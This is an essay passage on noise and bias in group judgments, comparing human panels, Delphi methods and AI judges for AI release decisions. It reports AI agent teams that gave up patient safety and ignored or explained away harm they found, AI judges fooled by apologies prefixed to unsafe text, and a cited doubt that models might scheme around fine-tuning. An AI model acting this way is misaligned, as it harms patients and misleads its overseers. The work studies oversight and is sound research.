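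A more recent experiment, *Wisdom of crowds and collective decision-making in a survival situation*, asked people to rank objects by how much they would help them survive. Groups that talked produced better rankings than individuals, but no better than a points system that combined the members' separate rankings. The study found that the groups had trouble making full use of what their members knew. It shows that discussion can fail to improve on combining separate rankings, but not exactly why, because it did not give particular members facts that the others lacked, as a hidden-profile experiment does.

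### Deference to rank

People may also give way to a senior colleague whose argument is no better than their own. Rastogi and colleagues tested this at the 2022 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. They randomly divided the reviewers and papers into two groups and let reviewers see one another's names during the written discussion in only one group.

The analysis covered papers with at least one senior reviewer, such as a professor or research scientist, and at least one junior reviewer, such as a doctoral student. For each paper, Rastogi and colleagues looked for the reviewer whose initial score best matched the conference's decision. This was the highest scorer for an accepted paper and the lowest for a rejected one.

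| Best match to the final decision | Names visible | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Senior reviewers only | 50% | 40% |
| Junior reviewers only | 25% | 29% |
| A tie between senior and junior | 25% | 31% |

The difference in seniors' influence is statistically significant, but not overwhelmingly so (p = 0.04). Seniors made up 63% of reviewers in the group with visible names and 58% in the other, which could account for a small part of the difference. They posted less often when their names were visible, so they did not gain influence by talking more.

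Deference can be reasonable, because senior reviewers may know more, and the trial did not measure which decisions were right. But if showing names changes the outcome, the decision depends on who holds each view as well as on the arguments. An AI company's panel may be more vulnerable to this than a conference. The members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, are colleagues appointed by the company's leadership. If a junior engineer who ran the tests attends the meeting, they may know the evidence best but have the least standing to contradict a vice-president. One remedy is to hide names, as the Delphi method does, though some conference reviewers reported that well-known researchers had revealed their identities in anonymous discussions to get their way.

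### Groups that did better after talking

In 2015, a speaker at a public event in Buenos Aires asked an audience of 5,180 people eight questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. They first had 20 seconds to answer each question alone. Then they formed groups of five and discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone privately answered all eight again. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) analysed the 280 groups that handed in complete answers.

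The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 members' initial answers. Individuals' own errors were also 31% smaller after the discussion. Answering a second time without discussion hardly helped. On the four questions that groups had not discussed, averages of the revised answers were less than 3% better. Navajas and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 100 students, and the average of four groups' answers again beat the average of the whole original audience.

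The groups did more than average their members' answers. Navajas and colleagues tried to reproduce the agreed answers with seven simple rules, including taking the mean, taking the median and adopting the most confident member's answer, but the groups were more accurate than any of the rules. The students mostly said they had shared arguments and reasoned together. Even if nobody in a group knows the height of the Eiffel Tower, one member may know how tall one floor of a building is, and another may remember how the tower compares with a familiar skyscraper.

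In the IARPA forecasting tournaments, trained volunteers who could debate their forecasts in teams were clearly more accurate than those who worked alone. The teams forecast many questions together and saw how each one turned out, so members could learn whose arguments deserved attention.

The advantage of discussion is clearest when a right answer is easy to recognise once somebody explains it. Suppose each of five people has a 30% chance of solving a puzzle, and anyone who solves it can convince the rest. The group then succeeds 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). A majority vote without discussion would be right only 16% of the time, because at least three of the five would have to find the answer separately. *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion* notes that when few people can solve a problem alone, the most common answer may be a shared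 misconception. Navajas and colleagues cite research in which groups outperformed even their best member on letters-to-numbers puzzles, and another study in which students reached the right answer through discussion when none of them had known it at the start.

### When confidence tracks knowledge

Most questions fall somewhere between a puzzle and a matter of taste, so groups have to decide whom to believe, and they often rely on confidence. When Navajas's students rated descriptions of their discussions out of 10, "we shared arguments" averaged 7.7, and following whoever sounded most confident came next, at between 6 and 7.

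In *Wise teamwork*, Silver, Mellers and Tetlock (2021) tested when discussion makes teams more accurate. They recorded 969 face-to-face discussions by 211 teams estimating things like distances, historical dates and share prices. Participants nearly always expected discussion to make their answers more accurate, but the results were mixed. Discussion was more likely to help teams whose more accurate members had also been more confident beforehand. When the confident members were wrong, the team still tended to follow them.

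How well confidence predicts accuracy depends on the task. In the survival exercise, confidence did not reliably predict correct answers, and giving confident people more weight did not improve the combined ranking. Confidence was more informative in an AI oversight experiment by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. People read debates between two AI models about unfamiliar scientific developments and decided which model was right. They were correct 61% of the time overall, and 74% of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100.

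Some of the readers then discussed the debate in small groups, with a neutral coordinator, for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, so discussion did not improve on reading alone. A vote on their separate judgments, weighted by confidence, was 65.3% accurate, compared with 62.5% for an ordinary vote. If there were 72 groups, which would fit these percentages, the weighted vote was right in two more groups than the ordinary vote. The readers were not experts and had all read the same text, so each had little knowledge that the others lacked.

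A company can't assume that its own experts' confidence is a sign of accuracy. If it keeps a record of their short-term predictions, it can test this by also recording how confident they were in each one. If confident members turn out to be no more accurate than hesitant ones, a discussion that gives confident members more influence will add noise to the panel's judgments without improving their accuracy.

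### Why the results differ

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the grant studies measured agreement and Navajas and colleagues measured accuracy. They too found that discussion made answers more alike within groups and more different between groups. But their groups' answers were less biased than a plain average of the members' first answers, and averaging several groups' answers removed much of the extra noise.

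Suppose, for example, that individual estimates are 10 points too high on average and have a standard deviation of 20. Discussion halves this bias to 5 points, but it also pulls members towards the first speaker's estimate, so the standard deviation of one panel's verdict rises from 8.9 to 12.6. Averaging the verdicts of more panels reduces the noise but not the bias.

| Panels of five | Expected squared error, members' private estimates averaged | Expected squared error, panels' verdicts after discussion averaged |
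|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 185 |
| 2 | 140 | 105 |
| 4 | 120 | 65 |
| 280 | 100 | 26 |

The average answer of four panels that talk is more accurate here than the average of 1,400 people who don't, but a single panel's answer is slightly less accurate than the average of its own members' answers. The real experiment had a similar pattern, in which one group's agreed answer was no more accurate than the average of its five members' separate answers, and the average of two groups' answers was no more accurate than the average of ten people's. The advantage appeared when three groups' answers were averaged. A company that holds one meeting about a release therefore can't count on the benefit that Navajas and colleagues found, because it came from averaging the results of several separate discussions.

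Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) have since adapted the procedure for groups of AI models in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, but no one seems to have tried it with the people on AI safety panels. Such a trial would need several panels for each case, and cases with known answers to show whether the bias falls.

The studies also differed in their questions and participants. Discussion has worked best when members could check an argument for themselves, when they had different knowledge, and when the better-informed members were also more confident. It has worked worst when the scale was vague or had no upper limit, and when nobody could prove a colleague wrong. Motives matter too. Nobody in the Buenos Aires audience stood to gain from a particular estimate of the Eiffel Tower's height, whereas a product manager may have a strong interest in a particular release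 date.

A single AI case can contain both kinds of question. A panel member who noticed that Astra's first browser attack had worked only on a copy with missing protections could have convinced the others in a minute. But to judge whether Astra had broken into "many" critical systems, the panel has to decide what "many" means, just as the grant reviewers had to decide among themselves what a 4 meant.

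## AI models as judges on a panel

An AI judge is an AI model that scores or rules on an AI system's work or behaviour. Companies already use AI judges to grade large numbers of test answers, and one could in principle sit on a release panel or replace it. An AI judge doesn't get tired, and it can judge a case again without remembering its first verdict. But its verdicts vary between runs, and models from different developers make many of the same mistakes.

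### Cheap repeats

The main attraction of AI judges is their low cost. According to *Scalable Delphi*, a three-round Delphi study with human experts typically takes three to four months, and each expert may charge several hundred dollars an hour. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to grade every response in a full security scan of another model, which added $5.25 to the cost of the scan. An AI judge can also give a written reason for each verdict for reviewers to check, although that reason isn't necessarily what produced the verdict.

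Occasion noise is easy to measure in AI judges because they are cheap and fast to run. Wunder and colleagues waited nine months before asking security analysts to rescore the same flaws, but a company can run an AI judge twice in an afternoon. Many researchers skip this check because they assume that a model on its least random setting always gives the same answer. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested this assumption in *Safer or Luckier?* by asking 11 models twice which of two answers was safer. Most models hardly changed their votes, but GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of them. Part of the cause is that servers group requests differently each time, which creates tiny numerical differences that can change a close verdict.

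### Epstein's 378 rulings

The amount of noise also depends on how much freedom the judge has. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) tested this with a wargame, because wargame referees also have to rule on cases without a correct answer. The game was about the July 2026 incident in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Scripted players, such as the AI lab and a regulator, proposed actions and claimed a chance of success for each. A referee turned each claim into a target number, and a 20-sided die roll decided whether the action succeeded.

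Epstein took 378 actions from nine games, kept the die rolls fixed, and changed only how the referee set the target.

| Procedure | Who sets the target | Equivalent in AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid | A formula in the rulebook | A fixed scoring rule |
| Semi-rigid | An AI judge that may adjust the rulebook's figure and must give reasons | A rubric with some discretion |
| Free | An AI judge, with no figure to start from | An overall grade |
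| Panel | Four AI judges working separately, with the median deciding | A jury |

In one case, a player claimed a 60% chance of success and the die showed 10. The rulebook set a target of 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling freely, set a target of 12 and added nothing, so the same action failed.

To measure occasion noise, Epstein ran two of the judges again on the same actions and counted how many outcomes changed. The last row shows how many changed when one model replaced the other.

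| Change | Semi-rigid | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 rules again | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro rules again | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro replaces Claude Opus 5 | 7.7% | 17.5% |

Moving the target by one point changes the outcome of only one roll in 20, so a 15.9% change in outcomes suggests that the target typically moved by about three points between runs, which is a lot on a 20-point scale.

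Most of the apparent disagreement between the two models was also occasion noise. Under the free procedure, two judges with the same views but this much occasion noise would have disagreed on about 14.7% of outcomes. That leaves a real difference of about three percentage points between the models, which nine games are too few to confirm. A company that ran each model once could easily mistake this noise for a difference in standards. The comparison is rough, because Epstein ran Opus inside an agent program for the repeats and without it for the swap.

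Copying the rulebook does not by itself explain why the semi-rigid judges were more consistent. Opus was more consistent than Gemini, even though it kept the rulebook's target in only 16.4% of its rulings, compared with 92.9% for Gemini.

The four-judge panel used models from four developers. Its verdict differed from the rulebook's on 40 of the 378 actions, but the number of successes rose only from 271 to 279, so the panel must have changed 24 failures to successes and 16 successes to failures. A company that checked only the overall pass rate would have missed most of these changes. Epstein never ran the panel a second time, so these results don't measure the panel's own noise.

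Contrary to Epstein's expectation, the panel's rulings were barely less stable when its members disagreed most. The panel departed from the rulebook on 10.5% of the actions with the widest spread of estimates and 9.1% of those with the narrowest. The judges' stated confidence was no better at identifying unstable rulings. They could answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 individual rulings, and their confidence never fell below 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1.

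Some of the game's conclusions depended on far fewer rulings than others. The conclusion that the players would adopt a condition on releasing future AI agents depended on 190 rulings. It held in all nine games on every judge's first run, and only one repeat run changed it, in a single game. The conclusion that a new generation of agents would resume its predecessors' work depended on 15 rulings. It held in six games under the rulebook and nine under the panel, and the number of games in which it held changed every time Epstein reran a judge. A red-team report's main finding could be just as unstable if it depends on a few graded conversations.

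The experiment measures stability, not correctness. The rulebook is consistent, but its formula uses the players' claims without checking them, so a player who boasts gets an easier target. An AI company could likewise remove all the noise from its severity grades by accepting whatever grade the product team proposed. Epstein did not ask human referees to rule on the same actions, so the results don't show whether people would have been more consistent or more accurate. Whether the results apply to ordinary AI grading is also untested.

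### Automated red-team scores

Security teams often test a model with thousands of automated attacks and report the share judged successful. Erez and colleagues studied this judging step in Garak, a widely used scanning tool. Most of Garak's evaluators follow simple rules, such as searching the response for typical refusal phrases. The researchers collected about 23,000 responses from three models and had an AI judge, Grok-4.1, grade them.

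The two methods disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six of them. In a category of misleading claims, they disagreed on 97%. Both methods graded the same responses to the same attacks, so a model could look safe or vulnerable depending only on which method graded it.

The AI judge usually did better than Garak's evaluators. Across the 22 unstable categories, its grades matched those of a separate AI checker, GPT-5.2, 89% of the time, compared with 72% for Garak's evaluators. For requests to write malware, the figures were 95% and 21%. Garak's evaluators did better in four categories. A majority vote of Grok-4.1 and two weaker models scored 88%, slightly worse than Grok-4.1 alone.

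These accuracy figures depend on GPT-5.2 being right. One of the researchers graded 200 of the responses by hand and agreed with it on 93% of them. But any mistake that Grok-4.1 and GPT-5.2 shared would have counted as a correct answer.

Erez and colleagues estimate that the choice of evaluator can move a reported success rate by up to 33 percentage points in either direction. This is a worst case because they set the margin equal to the share of responses on which Grok-4.1 and GPT-5.2 disagreed, and disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in the total, as they did in Epstein's panel.

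### Apologies that look like safety

An AI judge can also give the same wrong verdict every time. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had their 11 models compare pairs of answers that were identical except that one began with an apology. For example, one answer might be a set of tweets promoting the chemtrail conspiracy theory, and the other might be the same tweets with "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" added at the start. The two answers were equally unsafe, so the right verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic version almost every time. One model, Command R, leaned the other way.

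The effect was smaller when the two answers came from different models, as they would in a real comparison. In that case, adding an apology moved a model's win rate by up to 15 percentage points, and changing which answer came first moved it by up to 29. The judges that agreed most often with human graders were not always the hardest to fool, so a high agreement score doesn't rule out this problem.

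Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also built a jury of three models, chosen partly because they had opposite biases. The jury was much harder to mislead than most single judges, though apologies and answer order still affected it. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current ones. But a company could run the same test on its own judge by adding an apology to a few hundred answers it has already graded.

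### A statistical test for AI graders

Apologies are only one possible source of bias. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, notes that AI graders also tend to favour longer answers and answers from models in their own family. AISI's *LLM judges on trial* proposes measuring these biases with Bayesian generalised linear models, which can compare AI systems and assess the graders at the same time.

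The method predicts each grade from a weighted sum of factors, such as which model wrote the answer and whether a human or an AI graded it. For pass-or-fail grades, the sum usually represents the logarithm of the odds of a pass. Suppose humans pass half of a model's answers, so the odds are 1, and switching to an AI grader adds 0.85 to the sum. This multiplies the odds by about 2.34 (e^0.85), which raises the pass rate to 70%. If humans had passed 90% of the answers, the same increase in the sum would have raised the pass rate only to about 95%, because the rate can't exceed 100%.

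A single weight for the AI grader captures its general harshness or leniency, which is level noise. Researchers can add another weight for answers from models in the grader's own family, to see whether it is more lenient with those. The Bayesian part gives a range of plausible values for each weight. If a company has only 30 human-graded answers, the range will be wide, so the company will know not to rely on the correction yet. The weights describe how the AI grader differs from the humans, so they can't reveal an error that both make.

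### Delphi with AI experts

Some researchers have replaced the human experts in a Delphi study with AI models. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, did this to estimate how likely various doubts about a safety case were to be justified. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release.

The panel consisted of 50 copies of one model, GPT-4o-mini, assigned 40 different roles, such as economist or policy analyst. The copies went through up to five Delphi rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their answers fell below ten points. The final average gave more weight to copies whose answers changed least between rounds, which rewards stubbornness as well as knowledge.

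The researchers first tried the method on 100 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, about events after the model's training data ended. The AI panel's probabilities were better calibrated than the human forecasts, meaning they matched the actual frequencies more closely. But calibration is only one part of accuracy. If 40% of the events happened, a panel that gave every event a 40% probability would be perfectly calibrated without showing which events were more likely.

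They then ran the panel ten times on each doubt about the safety case. It gave a 71% chance that cyber risks could outpace monitoring, with a standard deviation of six points between runs, and a 19% chance that models might scheme and get around fine-tuning, with a standard deviation of five. Barrett and colleagues consider these results consistent, but the average of 50 independent experts should have varied less. If the experts' final answers had a standard deviation of ten points, their average would have a standard deviation of only about 1.4 points between runs (10/√50). The actual figures were between four and seven. The feedback may have shifted the whole panel's answers in a different direction each time, or the weighting may have let a few experts dominate the result.

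Even a few percentage points of noise can matter in a safety case. Barrett and colleagues calculated that to be 95% confident in a small part of an argument, when that part has seven independent components, a developer would need to be about 99.3% confident in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). A panel whose estimates vary by several points between runs can't show that a component has reached 99.3% rather than, say, 97%.

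*Scalable Delphi*, by Lorenz and Fritz, tested newer models on questions with known answers. The researchers gave five AI experts different personas, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. They showed the experts how well various AI agents had done on a set of hacking challenges, withheld one agent's result and asked the experts to predict it. Across three sets of challenges, the predictions of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the real results and were off by about five percentage points on average.

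These correlations are impressive, but they don't show that the Delphi method works, because each prediction came from a single round without feedback. The highest correlations are also partly due to the choice of questions. One set of challenges mixed three kinds of task with very different success rates, and within a single kind the correlation fell to 0.71. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the challenges, the correlation fell to 0.30 in that set and below zero in the other two. The models therefore relied mainly on prior information about particular AI systems, which may not help with a model that nobody has described yet.

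Lorenz and Fritz also gave AI panels the questions from SaferAI's pilot, in which two groups of human experts had estimated how much AI would help criminals write malware. The human groups' estimates were 16.6 points apart on average. GPT-5.1's were only 5.0 points from group A's, so they were at least 11.6 points from group B's. The AI panel therefore agreed more with group A than with group B, but nobody knows which group was right.

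In SaferAI's ransomware study, four of the five personas on each AI panel misread a question about how much victims pay when they do pay. The study's materials listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000, and these personas multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000. Using five personas gave almost no protection against the misreading. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake in the written reasons, reworded the question and ran it again, which removed the problem. With human experts, rerunning the question would have meant reconvening the panel.

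### Whether personas count as separate judges

Results from the ransom question suggest that personas change a model's writing more than its reasoning. In the ransomware study, *Scalable Delphi* compared the effect of changing the persona with the effect of changing the model.

| What differs between two AI experts | Average difference, first round | Average difference, after feedback |
|---|---|---|
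| Persona only | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Model only | 4.8 points | 4.4 points |

After one round of feedback, the personas' answers barely differed. On the malware questions, replacing all five specialists with identical "superforecasters" changed the panel's average answers by only two to three points.

Small differences don't prove that the experts shared errors, since they could all have been right. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured errors directly, though in the much more mundane task of labelling products for online shops. It used 21 combinations of models and prompts. The errors of two judges from the same model family had an average correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for judges from different families. If personas' errors had a correlation of 0.53, five personas would be equivalent to about 1.6 independent judges, and 50 would be equivalent to only about 1.9.

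An organisation can still use personas to collect different arguments, but it shouldn't count each one as a vote.

### Shared errors across developers

Using models from different developers helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another, counting the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, though they would almost never have been wrong together if their errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. On two other sets of questions, the best single model clearly beat the panel's majority vote.

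In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested more recent models on choosing the better of two answers. The table shows how many independent judges each panel was equivalent to, calculated with the same formula as for human experts with correlated errors.

| Panel | Task | Average correlation of errors | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | General answers | 0.56 | 1.4 |
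| The same three models (Hossain and colleagues) | Safety of answers | 0.60 | 1.4 |
| Ten judges built from five small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | General answers | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Six leading models and five small open ones (Hossain and colleagues) | General answers | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | Logic of sentences | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 combinations of models and prompts (*SynthAVE*) | Product labels | 0.36 | 2.6 |

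A panel can be accurate and still have a low number in the last column. On general answers, the three leading models were right 92% of the time on average, while the ten small judges were right 63% of the time. The leading models made few mistakes, but they tended to make them on the same questions.

The safety results are more worrying for a release panel, because combining the leading models made accuracy slightly worse. The models averaged 71%, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time. Adding the small models and three versions of Gemini raised the majority's accuracy to 71%, but the same additions lowered it from 93% to 92% on general answers. A company would have to test on its own cases whether a mixed panel is better.

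Counting correlated votes as independent evidence can also produce false confidence. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 questions and tested whether one set of answers was significantly better than another. In up to 28% of these comparisons, the difference was significant only if they counted every judge's vote as independent evidence. If three AI judges all call a jailbreak harmless, a company should therefore be only a little more reassured than if one judge did.

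### When agents check one another's work

Having AI agents criticise one another doesn't always catch mistakes. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach in teams that built things together, not in judging panels. In one task, a manager and eight coders, all running on the same model, wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

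The software had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but the team could not meet both goals. Even with no false alarms, catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would have cost an average of $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to decide which goal mattered more. Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for a team than for a single agent.

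Srinivasan and colleagues then tried having the coders review one another's work, adding dedicated reviewers, and sending everything to the manager for approval. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models. The agents mostly kept to their assigned parts. They were less likely than an agent working alone to test the finished software, and more likely to ignore or explain away the harm when they found it.

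The most reliable solution was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and put one coder in charge of safety for the whole system, with authority to change anyone's work. A release panel could develop a similar problem if one AI judge checks a model's biology results, another checks its hacking results, and none has to decide whether the whole release is safe. Because every agent in a team was a copy of the same model, the experiment can't show whether reviewers from another developer would have caught more.

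### Bots and professional forecasters

AI panels can be very accurate despite their shared errors. On Metaculus questions in summer 2026, a team of bots nearly matched a team of professional forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* uses a separate benchmark and concludes that AI models are now probably about as good as the best human forecasters.

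These results are compatible with the high correlations because those limit how much a team of bots can improve on its best member, not how good that member is. Forecasting also suits AI models because the answers arrive within months, so developers can see where their bots went wrong and correct a shared tendency to overestimate or underestimate. Release panels rarely get such feedback, so nobody can tune an AI judge for release decisions in the same way. But an AI model could join the experts in making short-term predictions.

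### What an AI judge could do on a panel

The evidence best supports using AI judges as repeat scorers, which grade many cases several times against a written rule. Suppose two runs of a judge disagree on 15.9% of cases, as two runs of Opus did when it ruled freely, and every case is equally unstable. Each run then departs from the judge's usual verdict about 8.7% of the time. If the company took the majority verdict of five runs, and then did the same with five new runs, the two majority verdicts would disagree on about 1% of cases. The real improvement would be smaller, because the instability is probably concentrated in close cases. Repeats also can't remove an error that every run shares, such as a preference for apologies.

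An AI judge is easy to rerun, which also makes it open to abuse. At the same 8.7% rate, someone who ran the judge ten times on one case would have a 60% chance of getting at least one unusual verdict, and could report only that one. A company should decide the number of runs in advance and keep all the results.

An AI judge could also be a useful extra vote. In the earlier example, five experts whose errors had a standard deviation of 20 points and a correlation of 0.4 produced an average with a standard deviation of 14.4. Adding a sixth expert like them would reduce this to 14.1, and adding five would reduce it to 13.6. Adding one equally noisy AI judge instead would reduce it to 13.3 if its errors had a correlation of only 0.2 with the experts'. Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for a safety panel, so the benefit is still hypothetical. It would also depend on the experts recording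 their estimates before seeing the AI's.

Using AI models to check the consistency of human panelists is promising, but there is less direct evidence for it. A model could search past verdicts for similar incidents with different grades and flag them for the panel to explain. It wouldn't need to determine which grade was right, and a false alarm would take up only a few minutes of the panel's time. A company could also give its questions to an AI panel before the human experts meet, and reword any that the AI panel's written reasons show to be ambiguous, like the one about ransom payments.

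The evidence doesn't support making an AI judge the final authority on a release. Human panels haven't proved their accuracy on these decisions either, but separate human panels can at least disagree, which is a sign that a case is difficult. If several AI companies relied on the same few models, or on different models with the same blind spots, they could all approve the same kind of dangerous release, and their agreement would look like confirmation that such releases were safe.

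## Choosing a procedure for a panel

To reduce noise, a company can pool private estimates, run Delphi rounds, hold a meeting, or combine these. Few experiments have compared more than two of these procedures on the same questions, and the differences in accuracy have been fairly small. The choice therefore depends largely on the task, especially how quickly the panel must answer and whether its members have seen different evidence.

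### Four procedures on the same questions

In *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, Graefe and Armstrong (2010) randomly assigned 227 students to 44 groups, 11 for each procedure. Most groups had four to six members. In a one-hour session, each group answered ten factual questions whose answers were percentages. For example, the students were told that 4.1% of Americans were 65 or over in 1900 and had to estimate the share in 2000.

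In a nominal group, members write down estimates alone, discuss them, and then write new estimates alone. The Delphi groups exchanged numbers and comments by computer over two rounds, without meeting. In both cases, the group's answer was the median of the final estimates. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out according to the right answer. People who think the price is too low buy, which pushes it up, and the last price is the group's answer.

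| Procedure | Average error (percentage points) | Questions on which it significantly beat meetings | Questions on which it did significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 | 2 | 0 |
| Nominal group | 5.92 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction market | 7.07 | 0 | 3 |
| Ordinary meeting | 7.21 | – | – |

Delphi's average error was 1.6 points (22%) lower than the meetings' error, but the overall differences between the four procedures were not statistically significant. With only 11 groups per procedure, the experiment could easily have missed a real advantage of this size. Delphi was the only procedure that did significantly better overall than a plain average of its members' first estimates.

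Earlier research is no more decisive. In Rowe and Wright's review, five studies favored Delphi over meetings and one favored meetings. Graefe and Armstrong excluded two papers that had not measured accuracy on numerical questions, which left three studies favoring Delphi and one favoring meetings. They also cite one experiment in which nominal groups were more accurate than Delphi and two that found no difference.

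The experiment probably overstated how well meetings work. The students had no boss present, and nobody held an important fact that the others lacked. Graefe and Armstrong expect meetings to do worse where there is a hierarchy, and structured procedures to help more where members have new information to share. Release panels often have both a hierarchy and members who know things the others don't.

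Eleven groups answered the same questions under each procedure, so the spread of their answers would show how much panel-to-panel noise each procedure leaves. Graefe and Armstrong compared average errors instead, but they put their data online, so other researchers could calculate the spread.

Participants liked nominal groups best, rating them first on seven of eight aspects, including satisfaction and effectiveness. Delphi participants reported the most disagreement but were the most confident in their group's answers, while those in meetings were the least confident. A company whose experts dislike anonymous questionnaires would lose little accuracy by using a nominal group, since its average error was 0.3 points higher than Delphi's.

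Prediction markets are a poor fit for release decisions, because a contract can't pay out until somebody knows the answer, and the price doesn't include the traders' reasons. They may work better for questions with a deadline, such as whether anyone will report a working jailbreak within a month. *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods*, a thesis from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, describes a field experiment in which markets did as well as Delphi on long-term forecasts.

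### The mediating assessments protocol

These procedures each produce one number, but a release decision combines many judgments. The mediating assessments protocol splits such a decision into parts, and the panel scores every part before discussing the whole. Kahneman, Sibony and the business professor Dan Lovallo describe it in the MIT Sloan Management Review article *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*. According to the NZ Herald, Kahneman told The Washington Post that one of its essential purposes was "basically to delay intuition".

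Their main example is a board considering an acquisition. For an AI release, the steps would be:

1. Before the test results arrive, the panel chooses a handful of questions that the decision depends on. These might be how much the model could help attackers, how hard its safeguards are to bypass, and how soon staff would notice misuse.
2. Staff write a chapter on each question, using only the evidence for that question. They end it with a rating of how strongly this evidence argues for or against release, leaving aside how important the topic is.
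3. The panel goes through the chapters one at a time. Members consider alone whether to accept or change the proposed rating, and then discuss it. Nobody comments on the release as a whole.
4. The chair displays all the ratings together. Only then does the panel discuss whether to release the model, and vote.

The panel can stop early if it finds a deal-breaker, such as proof that a single prompt switches off all the safeguards. Kahneman and his co-authors also advise answering make-or-break questions first.

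Scoring topics separately helps because a first impression can otherwise affect the ratings of later topics. Suppose a member rates five topics, and the error of each rating has a standard deviation of 20 points. If the errors are independent, the average of the five ratings has a standard deviation of 8.9 points. If an early impression gives the errors a correlation of 0.6, the standard deviation of the average is 16.5 points. Both results come from the formula for correlated judges, applied to one person's ratings of several topics.

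The protocol does less to reduce noise in how members weigh the topics. Two panels could agree on every rating and still vote differently if one gives more weight to the safeguards and the other to the model's abilities. Kahneman and his co-authors reject fixed weights, partly because executives dislike them and partly because the criteria can interact. For example, slow detection of misuse matters little if a model can't do anything dangerous.

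Kahneman's early work suggests a compromise. In 1956, he had interviewers in the Israeli Army score recruits on six traits instead of giving one overall rating. The simple average of the six scores predicted later performance better than the old overall ratings had. An intuitive rating made after the six scores was also useful, and combining it with the average gave the best predictions. A release panel could likewise show the average of its ratings beside its vote and explain any large difference.

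The evidence for the protocol comes mostly from hiring, where dozens of studies have found that structured interviews lead to more accurate decisions. Employers can see how their recruits turn out, while a release panel may never learn whether it was right. Kahneman and his co-authors also describe a venture capital firm that adopted the protocol and believed it had made several better investments, but write that "quantitative effects will take years to assess".

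AI companies could apply the protocol to safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a process in which a developer writes the case, a reviewer examines it and a decision-maker uses it. Since a safety case breaks its conclusion into smaller claims, different reviewers could rate different claims before anyone discusses the conclusion.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that little empirical evidence shows that safety cases work, and that critics think they give false assurance. Numerical estimates can add to that false assurance. Their illustrative case defines unacceptable risk as at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. A panel whose members' estimates differ by several percentage points can't tell whether a model's risk is below that limit. It would do better to report that the evidence is too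 weak to tell.

### The order of information and decision observers

*Noise* advises organisations to control what experts see and when. An expert should judge the relevant evidence before seeing other people's opinions or any other facts that could sway the judgment. For example, someone who scores a model's biology results should record a score before learning the planned launch date or the hacking team's conclusion. If later information changes the score, the company should keep both versions.

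There is good evidence that the order in which people receive information affects their judgments. Research on job interviews cited in MIT Sloan Management Review found that first impressions disproportionately affect the outcome. But this doesn't prove that withholding information improves verdicts, and somebody has to decide what to withhold. A launch date, for example, is irrelevant to a model's abilities, but it affects whether engineers have time to repair the safeguards.

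*Noise* also recommends a decision observer, who watches a panel for signs of bias, usually with a checklist. The observer might note that members settled on a conclusion before reading the evidence, or that nobody answered an objection. The rationale is that people notice other people's biases more easily than their own. Few studies seem to have directly tested whether observers make panels more accurate or less noisy. A company could test this by sending observers to a random half of its red-team meetings and having separate reviewers grade the same findings. The observer should not report to the meeting's chair, because few employees will tell their manager in public that the discussion was biased.

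### One decision under three procedures

Suppose five members of a release panel privately put the chance that a model meets a dangerous capability threshold at 10%, 20%, 25%, 30% and 80%. Company policy requires stronger safeguards if the panel's median estimate is 28% or more. The member who estimated 80% has seen a test that the others have not. In that test, the model had better tools and completed an attack that it had failed in the official report.

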